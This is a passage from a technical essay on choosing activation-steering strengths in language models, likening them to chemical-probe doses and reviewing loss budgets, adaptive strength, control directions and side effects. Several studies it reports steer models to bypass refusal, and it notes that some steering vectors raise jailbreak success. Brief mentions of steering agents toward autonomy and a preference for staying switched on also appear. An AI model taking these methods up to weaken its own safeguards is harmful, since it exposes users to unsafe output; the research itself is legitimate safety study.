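*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely creates activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Yet gentle steering often leaves a model fluent, so if "unfamiliar" activations are what break it, the word must mean more than lacking an exact match. How far the activation lies from ordinary ones and how later layers respond should matter, but the proof doesn't measure either.

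The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study that measured a crude version of that distance. The study used sparse autoencoders to erase concepts, then checked whether the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range. At a typical strength, between 44.7% and 100% of them did, depending on the autoencoder. Common edits can therefore push activations out of the ordinary region, though checking length alone would miss activations with a normal length but an unfamiliar direction.

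Some of the damage may come specifically from disrupted attention. Attention uses vectors called queries to select which earlier tokens to draw on. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered these queries in Llama 3.1 8B and found that this greatly reduced the model's attention to important tokens. Performance on other tasks fell quickly as strength rose. Restricting the steering to preserve attention to those tokens prevented most of the loss and only slightly weakened the intended effect. Most researchers instead add vectors to the residual stream, but the same problem could arise there because later layers compute their queries from that stream.

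The damage depends on the choice of vector as well as the steering strength. Xu and colleagues trained a vector to increase preference while preserving ordinary prediction. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for the usual vector, which is a difference between averages.

### How steering curves differ from binding curves

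Steering curves initially resemble binding curves. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered models towards fear and sadness and away from toxic language. In all three cases, the intended effect levelled off, while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply beyond the chosen strength. Similarly, once a compound has nearly filled its target, adding more mainly increases off-target binding.

Concentration and steering strength work on different scales, though. Doubling a compound's concentration doubles the ratio of occupied to free copies of a protein. In the simplified model of steering, each unit added to α multiplies the odds of the concept. Going from α = 2 to α = 5 in the joy example multiplies the odds of a joy word by about 190. A pharmacologist would need about 190 times the concentration to raise the odds of binding by as much. Steering strength therefore behaves more like the logarithm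 of a concentration, at least until normalisation flattens the curve. An increase that looks small, such as from 2 to 5, can take the output from a weak effect to collapse.

Tokens also compete with one another in a way that proteins usually don't. When the compound is plentiful, its binding to one protein doesn't limit its binding to another, and the occupancy of an off-target never falls as the concentration rises. Token probabilities must sum to 1, so an unwanted word like "hungry" can become common at a low steering strength and vanish at a higher one because other tokens have become more likely. Its disappearance doesn't mean that the steering has become more selective.

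The most important difference is that a probe's effect on its target has a limit, while a steering push can keep growing. Once occupancy reaches 100%, a higher concentration does nothing more to the target. In the joy example, raising α from 5 to 50 would add almost nothing to the probability of joy words, yet in a real model it would move the activation ten times as far.

Forcing a cell to overproduce a protein is a closer comparison. The protein can reach levels well above any the cell normally contains, where it may have effects it never has at normal levels. A biologist who sees a change in such a cell has to ask whether it reflects the protein's normal function or just the excess. The same question applies when steering moves a model's activation further along the joy direction than any joyful text would.

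The intended effect can even fall as steering strength rises. In one of Pinto's experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model acting as an agent, the response reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, as the text collapsed. A standard dose-response curve fitted to these results put the midpoint at 37, past the collapse, which made the agent seem to need far more steering than the chat model. A simpler method, which took the strength at which the response first reached half, suggested that the agent needed slightly less. Pinto excluded the result. Unlike occupancy, a cell's response to a compound can also fall as the concentration rises, for instance when the compound starts to kill the responding cells.

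### Side effects at small strengths

At a low dose, the compound with a hundredfold preference occupies its target nearly 100 times as much as the off-target. Lowering the dose further won't improve that ratio, but 100 to 1 is already good.

Steering often starts from a worse ratio of intended to unintended effects because the directions for different concepts overlap. Suppose a vector for joy has an alignment of 0.3 with the direction for politeness. Each unit of movement towards joy then also adds 0.3 units towards politeness, however small α is. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that the intended effect of ordinary steering and its spillover into other values grew roughly in proportion. A geometric correction to the vectors increased the intended effect while keeping spillover below 50%, which lowering the strength alone would not have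 achieved.

In an earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), steering toward one concept leaves the probability of other concepts unchanged. The theory assumes that concept directions are at right angles. Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast their results with this theory, and expect the probabilities of other concepts to change too where concepts overlap.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports pairs of behaviours in which steering the first amplifies the second, but steering the second suppresses the first. Overlap between the steering vectors can't fully explain this, because the overlap between joy and politeness, for example, is the same whichever one is steered. Later layers must also respond differently to the two vectors.

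Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions in which a small change to the steering vector has an unusually large effect on behaviour. Removing these "sharp" components shortened a typical vector by less than 3% and barely changed its direction, but reduced the sensitivity of its effect by a median factor of 4. When they steered along the sharp directions themselves, behaviour moved the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the experiment. A small component of a vector can therefore have a much larger effect than its length suggests. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) starts from the related observation that disturbing some directions does more damage than disturbing others, and searches for the least disruptive change that still produces the wanted alignment.

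Average loss is a poor way to detect such effects. In the simplified model, it grows with the square of α, while the probability of a particular word changes in direct proportion to α when α is small. In the "hungry" version of the example, steering at α = 0.1 adds only 0.0006 to the loss but raises the probability of "hungry" by 0.8 percentage points, four times the gain for "ecstatic", the word the steering was meant to promote.

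## Setting a maximum steering strength

A recommended maximum concentration is useful because every laboratory that orders UNC1999 gets the same molecule. But researchers usually compute a new steering vector for each model, layer and set of example prompts, so a limit on α for one vector is a poor guide to the limit for another. No public list of limits seems to exist, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe current practice as ad hoc tuning. Their theory predicts a range of useful strengths, but that range changes with the prompt.

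Researchers can still share a procedure for finding a limit. They decide how much loss of the model's general ability they will accept, then look for the strengths that produce the intended effect without exceeding that loss. These strengths are the usable range, and its upper end is the closest equivalent to a chemical probe's recommended maximum concentration.

Pharmacologists limit a compound's concentration to keep it from binding too many other proteins, which would undermine the conclusion about its target. A steering limit based on lost ability preserves the model's performance, but a vector that works through the wrong concept may leave exam scores unchanged and so pass. In this respect the steering limit is closer to the concentration at which a compound starts to poison cells.

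### Early measurements of the damage

The now standard steering method averages over many pairs of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests by the method's developers, strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, by only a couple of percentage points.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, found larger losses in open-ended conversation. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model towards harmlessness by adding vectors at 21 of its 32 layers and at every token. Strengths high enough to make the model safer could lower its score by a full point on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. In a footnote, they compared the loss to halving the computing power spent on pre-training, the long first stage in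 which a model learns from raw text. The comparison applies only to "some cases" and to a model from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) repeated the comparison and urged researchers to report such losses, which many steering papers had either not measured or underestimated.

Stickland's team also reduced the damage by training the model to answer harmless prompts the same way with or without a steering vector before steering it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, succeeded 44% less often than against the original model, while the MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%. This method raises the maximum strength by changing the model, so it suits someone who wants a safer chatbot but not someone studying what the vector did in the original model.

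### Choosing a strength within a loss budget

In November 2026, Raj introduced a fixed procedure for finding a limit on steering strength. The study covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, a preference for staying switched on, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj let the steered model lose at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy, an allowance called the loss budget.

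For each behaviour, Raj computed the vector from one set of examples and used a second set to pick the layer where steering had the largest effect. Each example offered two answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour. Raj measured lost ability only after fixing the layer, by testing the model at nine strengths from −2 to 2, including zero. The tests were all multiple-choice and consisted of MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

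Raj calculated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each of the three tests. A strength met the budget only if the lower end of every interval stayed within it. Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour from those that met the budget, or left the model unsteered if none of them was useful.

Raj then tested the chosen strength, without changing it further, on new examples of the behaviour and new exam questions. It passed if the effect was still clearly above zero and all three tests still met the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

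| Loss budget | Cases with a strength above or below zero | Survived on new data | Survivors as a share of those cases | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but the exam scores met the budget in only 9. The exam criterion is so strict that some of these failures may not involve any real loss. If steering changes the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, and as many answers improve as get worse, accuracy is unchanged, but the 95% interval still extends to about −1.1 points, which breaks the budget. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect such conservative bounds. Luck probably contributed too, since some of the strengths chosen after the first round may have passed it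 only by chance.

The 3-point budget is more informative because it allows for this uncertainty, but more than a quarter of the chosen strengths still failed on new data. A researcher who publishes a limit based on a single round of tests would often be wrong.

A common limit is also unlikely to work for all models. Mistral did best at the 1-point budget, keeping 4 of its 5 strengths while Llama 2 kept none of its 3. But at 3 points Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14, and Qwen did best, with 12 of 14. The test that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three, so checking only one of these tests would have made some limits too high.

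Within the budgets, steering had a modest effect. Across the 109 different settings Raj chose, it moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, on both the old and the new examples. Raj tested strengths only up to 2, in steps of 0.5, so the limits are rough, and some vectors might have tolerated higher strengths.

### Does the effect depend on the direction?

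A steering strength within the budget can still change the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. Raj checked for this with matched control directions, which lack the intended concept but are as long or as disruptive as the steering vector.

One kind of control was a random direction of the same length as the real vector. Raj made another kind from the same examples as the real vector, but randomly swapped the positive and negative answers in about half the pairs before averaging. The most demanding kind was a random direction whose strength Raj adjusted until it disturbed the model's next-word probabilities about as much as the real vector did, measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. Raj made 20 controls of each kind for every setting. The last column of the table shows how often the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls, which means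 nearly all 20.

| Direction | Average effect on the behaviour | Settings in which the real vector beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Real steering vector | 0.124 | |
| Random, equally long | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled examples, equally long | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Random, equally disruptive | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages understate the controls' effects. A random direction is as likely to raise a behaviour as to lower it, so even large effects cancel out. The last column avoids this problem and still favours the real vector in most settings, so a large push in any direction would not have had the same effect.

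The shuffled controls came closest to the real vector, probably because shuffling doesn't fully remove the concept. With 200 pairs, chance might leave 107 in the correct order and 93 reversed. The average then keeps a small part of the original direction, and scaling the average back up to full length magnifies that part. In other shuffles, that part points the opposite way. A shuffled control is therefore like an inactive compound that still binds the target weakly, and it can make a good steering vector look unspecific.

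Raj cautions that these results don't show that the vector is the model's one true representation of the behaviour, because a vector that combines sycophancy with politeness would also beat random directions. Raj ran the controls only at strengths within the budgets, so they don't show whether the direction matters as much at higher strengths.

### Abilities outside the budget

The 3-point budget applied to three tests, so Raj measured two other abilities at the strengths chosen under it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, more than three times the budget.

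The GSM8K figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems, each worth 1.6 points, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. But the losses tended to grow with relative strength, as one would expect if steering caused them. The multiple-choice format may explain why the protected tests didn't show these losses, since the model only has to favour the right option. In GSM8K it writes out a solution under steering at every token, and one wrong step can spoil all the later ones.

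The intended behaviour was also less reliable in free writing. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, and positive steering slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. Some of these vectors had passed every multiple-choice check.

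Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered models that were summarising conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Above a strength of about 2, the models first began to invent facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the concept. An exam would also miss the invented facts, and a fluent summary containing them would do well on perplexity, so a budget for summarisation needs a test of accuracy against the source.

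The tolerable strength also depended on the vector. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was steered for sentiment, its summaries matched human-written ones about equally well at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. When it was steered for toxicity, they matched substantially less well at strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues think the model's safety training counteracts steering toward toxic text until the steering is strong enough to disrupt the model's writing altogether.

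Adding a prompt can reduce the steering strength needed. When Braun and colleagues also asked Gemma 3 12B for an optimistic or pessimistic summary, a strength of 0.5 shifted the sentiment about as much as 1.5 did with steering alone. Adding a prompt is a good way to stay below a limit when the aim is to control the model's output. In an experiment on what the vector represents, though, the prompt would be a confound because it causes the same effect.

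### From chat to agents

The Chemical Probes Portal tells users to check a probe again in a new cell type, and Pinto's 2026 study gives a reason to recheck steering strength in a new setting. Researchers mostly choose strengths in ordinary chat, but companies increasingly use the same models as agents that plan, call tools and read the results over several turns. Pinto steered six models, using identical vectors in both settings. Pinto tried to bypass refusal in some tests and to induce a behaviour in others, which gave eight pairs of model and aim.

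For each pair, Pinto tried at least five strengths in each setting, fitted an S-shaped curve, and read off its midpoint, the EC50. The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| Model | Aim | EC50 in chat | EC50 as an agent | Shift | Agent's EC50 relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 | 121% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 | 99% |
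| OLMo 2 7B | Bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 | 36% |
| Starling 7B (excluded) | Bypass | 7.3 | 6.9 | −0.4 | 95% |
| OLMo 2 7B (excluded) | Induce | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.4 | 222% |

In four of the six included pairs, the agent needed clearly less steering than chat. For bypassing refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, using the chat EC50 in an agent would mean steering at 2.8 times the agent's EC50. In Llama, using the chat EC50 would steer the agent slightly below its EC50.

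Pinto shows that comparing the settings at a single strength, as many researchers would, gives an answer that depends on the strength chosen. For inducing the behaviour in Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect in the agent was 10 times the effect in chat at the low end of the strength range and 0.84 times at the high end. In all five pairs for which Pinto calculated this ratio, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

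The shape of the curves explains most of this. When one S-curve rises earlier than another, the two differ greatly at low strengths. Near the top, both are close to their maximum, so the ratio is close to 1 however far apart their midpoints are, and small differences in height can put it slightly above or below 1. Measured at a single strength for each model, the ratio was 1.00 for Llama and 1.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B, although their midpoints had shifted in opposite directions.

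Relative strength doesn't solve the problem. In the five pairs where Pinto compared lengths, the activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, so the same α was a stronger push relative to their length. That should lower the EC50 in every model, but Llama's rose. Before measuring the shift for Gemma, Pinto also publicly registered a forecast that the agent would need more steering, but it needed 38% less. For now, the only dependable way to find an agent's limit is to test that agent.

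One independent researcher did this work on open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using a single agent set-up with dummy tools. The evidence that midpoints shift is much stronger than the evidence that they shift in both directions, which depends on Llama alone. Under a stricter rule about which strengths to include, Llama's interval just reaches zero. Pinto notes that the design was also worse at detecting upward shifts, because a large one would have pushed the midpoint beyond the usable strengths.

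### A shift produced by collapsed text

Pinto excluded the largest upward shift in the table, +20.4, although it would have been the best support for a two-way effect. The shift comes from the OLMo agent for which only 23% of outputs were still coherent at a steering strength of 30, and only 1% at 43.

The curve-fitting program put a single falling curve through the data, so the curve's midpoint of 37.1 is roughly the strength at which the agent stopped producing usable text. Subtracting the chat midpoint of 16.7 gave the shift of +20.4. The simpler estimate, which assumes no curve, gave a shift of −3.6.

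Pinto doesn't accept −3.6 as the corrected answer either, and treats the shift as unknown. That seems right, since there are so few coherent outputs near the top of the range. The error would be easy to miss in a paper that reported only the fitted midpoint, because a curve-fitting program returns a number whether or not the data support it.

The rule that removed this case in effect sets a maximum strength. Pinto compared each vector with random directions of the same length and found the strength above which the vector separated chat from agent behaviour no better than the random directions did. Pinto excluded a pair if either midpoint was above that strength. This limit is closer in purpose to a pharmacologist's concentration limit than a loss budget is, because above it the result no longer depends on the particular vector.

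### Whether larger models have a narrower range

If stronger models tolerate less steering, the usable range could eventually disappear. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, reports an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models that seems to show this. The author asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) and increased the steering strength until the model called it an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations for "owl" and "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. Five short Python problems measured general ability.

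Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code. The largest models became incoherent before they produced "owl", so they had no usable range. When the test was repeated on the three smaller models with two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, the range was again narrower in larger models.

The author presents this as a sign of a possible problem, not an investigation of it, and suspects that steering a model towards a specific false fact is unusually hard. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so that one added vector can't override them. Steering a model's tone, or how likely it is to treat a prompt as a test, might be easier. The author also acknowledges that they may not be very good at steering.

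Commenters objected that the experiment used the simplest method, and suggested testing more layers and more varied questions. One argued that concepts may have more complicated shapes in larger models, in which case pushing in a straight line would fail but a better method would still work. Another had tested a weight-based technique on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and had seen no clear decline. The author replied that having to keep inventing better methods would still be worse than having one that lasts.

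Another weakness of the vector for the bird question is that it subtracted "hawk" from "owl", although the correct answer was "falcon". Steering therefore had to make "owl" more likely than "falcon" while doing little to suppress "falcon", and a larger model is probably more confident in that answer. The vectors for the other two questions did subtract the correct answer, but the author tried them only on the smaller models.

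Studies with more models disagree with one another. Braun and colleagues steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models were easier to control and stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, the opposite of the forum result. They suggest that extra layers help a model absorb the disturbance. But they used the same raw coefficients for every model, so the larger models may have been steered less strongly relative to their activations.

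*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined score for success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 setups, the larger in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. In the Pythia series, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts, out of 23, grew from 5 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion.

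Wu, Zhao and Chen's audit, which corrected for units and chose the settings separately for each model, found no clear trend across five sizes. These results don't support a general rule that larger models have a narrower range. The forum experiment's result may still hold for false facts, since none of the larger studies tested whether a model would contradict a fact it normally gets right. All of them used open models that are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so they offer little guidance about those.

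### Adapting the strength to each input

A single α steers every token equally, even when a token needs no steering. Several methods instead calculate a separate strength for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest strength that keeps the activation among those the model produces when it shows the intended behaviour without steering.

They first collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour. They compress these to the few dimensions that account for 40% of the variation, because distances are unreliable when there are thousands of dimensions and few examples. Then they measure how far each activation lies from the centre of the group, counting a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which the group varies little. The distance that contains 95% of the examples becomes the boundary, d₉₅. For a new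 activation h, the method chooses

α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ d₉₅

The square of this distance is a quadratic function of α, so the method can solve for α directly at every token. If no value of α brings the activation inside the boundary, the method uses the value that brings it closest.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose the group centres on 10, its upper boundary is 14, and the steering vector has a length of 5. An activation at 4 gets α = 2 and one at 9 gets α = 1, so both end up at 14. The method therefore moves every activation to the upper boundary of the normal range rather than to its centre. It uses the maximum as the dose, which is the opposite of what Sterling and colleagues advise users of chemical probes to do.

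Vogels and colleagues compared adaptive steering with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score for free writing is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, and it is negative if steering spoils more answers than it corrects. Averaged over the models and three sets of prompts, adaptive steering scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1 and 0.27 for 1.5. Adaptive steering produced slightly less natural text than a fixed strength of 1, as measured by perplexity (4.7 versus 4.3).

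The benefit of adaptive steering depended on the behaviour. For refusal, adaptive steering scored 0.86, while a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.84 with lower perplexity. Most of the gain came from hallucination and a preference for immediate reward, where the fixed strengths often had almost no effect.

Adaptive steering may have performed better there partly because it steered more strongly. Vogels and colleagues give the figures only for Gemma 2 2B, where the adaptive method's average strength over all layers and tokens was between 1.5 and 4 times that of the fixed method. The adaptive method also skips layers where the vector separates the two groups of examples poorly. A fairer test would give the fixed method the same layers and the best strength for each model.

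A comparison with MERA, a rival adaptive method, shows why the boundary matters. MERA also calculates a strength for each token, but it has no rule that keeps the activation within the normal range. On the refusal prompts, its perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering, and its output sometimes broke down into fragments. But Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA on text messages, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

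A steered activation within the boundary can still be abnormal in dimensions the method doesn't check, because the compressed representation leaves out 60% of the variation. The examples also come from the last token of a prompt, while the method steers every token of the answer. Still, the boundary is one of the few limits that can be computed without first steering the model hard enough to damage it.

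In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) decide when to steer by training a small classifier at each layer. It scores how much a token's activation resembles those from toxic text, from 0 to 1. They multiply the steering strength by that score, so harmless text gets almost no steering. The classifier reuses the 32 toxic sentences used to build the steering vector, so it needs only 32 additional neutral sentences.

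This comparison handles strength better than most because it holds every method to the same limits on performance loss. Perplexity may rise by at most 5% and the MMLU score may fall by at most 3%, and each method uses the strength that lowers toxicity most within those limits. Without steering, 25.5% of the outputs of Qwen 2.5 1.5B were toxic. Ordinary steering reduced this to 13.7%, and the adaptive version to 8.6%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 29.4%, 14.2% and 9.8%. The adaptive version reduced toxicity more within the same limits because less of its performance loss came from steering text that didn't need it.

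Other designs differ mainly in how they treat unfamiliar inputs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) sets the length of the push to the distance from the activation to the nearer of two averages, one for requests the model accepts and one for those it refuses. An activation far from both therefore gets a large push. Dalili and colleagues instead weaken the push as a prompt becomes less like the examples used to build the vector, and switch it off if the prompt is further from those examples than anything in a reference set. Their rule is more cautious, since nobody has evidence of what the vector does to such prompts.

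Steering less often can also weaken the intended effect. Braun and colleagues switched the vector off for any token that was already further towards the behaviour than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the summaries, but it also weakened control over sentiment and readability.

Adaptive strength is more useful for controlling a model than for finding out what a direction represents. If the model responds more to one prompt than to another, the cause may be the concept or just stronger steering. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to record the strength at every token and apply the control directions at the same strengths. The classifier can also hide a vector's side effects by preventing steering on the text where they would appear.

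## Effects of strong steering that the intended concept does not explain

Strong steering can change a model in three ways that the intended concept doesn't explain. A large enough push in any direction disrupts the model. A vector can also carry something besides the concept it is named after, such as a writing style. And steering one behaviour can alter a related one that general tests don't measure. These effects need separating because a control that detects one can miss the others.

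### Disruption from any large push

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) steered two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards mathematical concepts. For each concept, another model wrote up to 90 short texts. The steering vector was the average activation on those texts minus the average over all the concepts. Gangloff expressed its strength relative to the median length of the activations.

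Gangloff ran the finished text through the unsteered model and measured how far its activations lay along the concept's vector. At moderate strengths, up to 0.55, adding the vector raised this reading and subtracting it lowered it. From 1.3 upwards, subtracting the vector raised the reading instead, by 28 to 209 times its normal spread. Readings for other concepts rose too, and at 1.3 the subtracted concept ranked only between 62nd and 68th of 136. The subtracted output that Gangloff inspected was stray punctuation. Similarly, many assays turn positive near a chemical's toxic dose.

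Disruption may also contribute at moderate strengths. Gangloff asked a second model which of two texts, one steered and one not, was more about the concept. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 0.36 gave a score of −0.18, where 0 means no difference. But random directions gave −0.11, so more than half of the apparent effect may have come from disruption that steering in any direction would cause.

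### Effects that belong to the direction

Gangloff also built vectors in a more common way, by subtracting the average for a single set of general mathematical texts. At a strength of 1.3, these vectors filled 94% of the text with connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". Random directions didn't do this, but one made the 7-billion-parameter model repeat "reciprocal" and "[blue]".

The connectives came from something the vectors had in common, so the fact that random directions can't reproduce them doesn't count in favour of a particular vector, as it normally would. Vectors for different concepts had an average alignment of about 0.74 with one another, so the vectors for "ring" and "tree", for example, were largely the same. The shared part seems to represent the style of a mathematical derivation. Subtracting the average over all concepts removes it, but Gangloff also saw repeated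 connectives in collapsed text from the corrected vectors.

The concept is slow to appear because the vector barely points towards the concept's name. Gangloff estimated which direction most strongly makes the model write each name. Vectors for mathematical concepts had a median alignment of 0.01 to 0.02 with that direction, so promoting the name equally well would take a push 50 to 100 times as long as one along the direction itself, and the text collapses long before that. For emotion vectors, the average alignment was 0.06 to 0.09, which would require a push 11 to 18 times as long.

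A measurement that relies on the vector can hide this failure. When Gangloff inserted one real sentence about a concept into a text, without naming the concept, the reading rose by 0.15 and the second model detected the change. Steering raised the reading by 0.21, but the second model detected almost no difference in what the text was about.

Strong steering can fail partly because the vector promotes a single word. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. The word "Imagine" contributed about 10% of the vector's length, and at strengths above 2 that word overwhelmed the rest. Xu removed the part that promotes "Imagine", but scores for the Gemma 2 models still collapsed at strengths of 1.5 and above, so that word can't be the whole cause.

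### Five traits and one axis

Yap's vectors for five traits of an AI agent had effects that you wouldn't expect from their names. The table gives the effects at a steering strength of 2, measured in standard deviations across 50 tasks.

| Vector | Pattern as strength rises | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy | Effect on useful tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Grows, then collapses | +0.94 | +0.94 | +1.00 |
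| Deference | Grows, then collapses | −0.52 | +0.52 | +0.75 |
| Tool use | Breaks down, then recovers | +0.62 | +0.68 | +0.62 |
| Persistence | Suppresses activity | −0.52 | +1.29 | +0.25 |
| Risk-taking | Suppresses activity | +0.40 | +1.29 | +0.26 |

All five vectors made the agent ask the user for help less often. Steering towards deference made the agent less deferential by Yap's measure, and steering towards persistence made it stop sooner. Yap therefore concludes that the vectors mainly act on one axis of agency.

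The evidence is good for the autonomy, deference and tool-use vectors, which led the agent to take other actions instead of asking questions. Those actions still differed between vectors. With the autonomy vector, the agent ran code and searched the web about equally often, while with the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% of its tool calls were web searches.

The evidence is much weaker for persistence and risk-taking. These two vectors had the largest effects on autonomy in the table, but they mostly suppressed activity, and an agent that does nothing also scores as autonomous. Yap compared the vectors only with the unsteered model and with each other, so random directions might have had the same effect.

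Yap also reports that no vector affected its own trait more than every other trait. For autonomy and deference, this was inevitable, because the two measures are exact opposites and so always change by the same amount. The vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that steering in different directions can produce the same behaviour. But most of them act at different layers, and Yap says that comparisons across layers are hard to interpret.

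The recovery of the tool-use vector also calls for caution. The share of tasks without tool calls rose from 38% to 58% at a strength of 2, then fell to 26% at a strength of 3. The average number of useful calls reached 4 per task, but the effect size was only 0.39, which implies a very wide spread. A few runs with dozens of searches probably account for much of that average.

One of Yap's tests counts against general disruption as the explanation for the autonomy vector's effect. The vector had no clear effect at the same strength when Yap added it only while the agent wrote, and not while the agent read the task.

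### Changes in related behaviour

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and steering can reduce these refusals. Goyal and Daumé built vectors for this purpose in five ways and tested them on four models. To preserve proper refusals, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour.

The table shows the results for the usual vector, a difference between averages. The last two columns give the share of safe responses to harmful requests, first for plain requests and then for requests disguised by jailbreak prompts.

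| Model | Harmless requests answered | Change in MMLU score | Safe, plain requests | Safe, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | −7 points | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | −3 points | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | +1 point | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0 points | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General ability mostly survived, with no statistically clear change in MMLU, and safety on plain requests held up fairly well. Safety on disguised requests fell in every model, so a researcher who tested only knowledge and plain requests would have missed the main side effect.

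Another of the five methods puts the vector at right angles to the model's direction for refusing truly harmful requests. This reduced the damage in most cases, but safety on disguised requests still fell by 9 to 25 percentage points. Removing the overlap between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that changing one behaviour will leave the other unaffected.

Goyal and Daumé found that, in one layer of Qwen, activations for disguised harmful requests lay close to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model comply with apparently harmless requests would therefore also make it comply with the disguised ones. If this explanation is right, the vector may have the effect it is named for, and the error lies in how the model represents the request. The case resembles a selective probe whose target has many roles in the cell. Complying with disguised harmful requests still endangers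 users, but it is weaker evidence that the vector represents the wrong concept.

Goyal and Daumé chose one strength for each vector, using separate examples, and didn't measure safety over a range of strengths, so their study can't show how the damage depends on strength. But they found that the vectors that most reduced needless refusals were often the ones that most weakened safety. Similarly, models steered to rely more on a supplied text kept their general abilities but were more easily misled by irrelevant passages.

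Vectors with no obvious connection to safety can also make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Steering Externalities*, a 2026 conference paper, reports this effect for vectors with harmless aims such as better reasoning or tidier formatting, with jailbreak success rates rising above 80% on standard tests.

In a broader benchmark, *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered two models to change social bias, harmful output or hallucination, then measured ten other behaviours, including sycophancy and moral judgement. Some combinations of model, method and target severely changed these other behaviours. For most methods, the team had already discarded directions that disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, so a limit on general disruption probably can't prevent changes in related behaviour.

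### How the controls work

Researchers can use five kinds of control to tell these effects apart. The comparisons with chemistry are approximate.

| Control | What it keeps from the real vector | Closest chemical equivalent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
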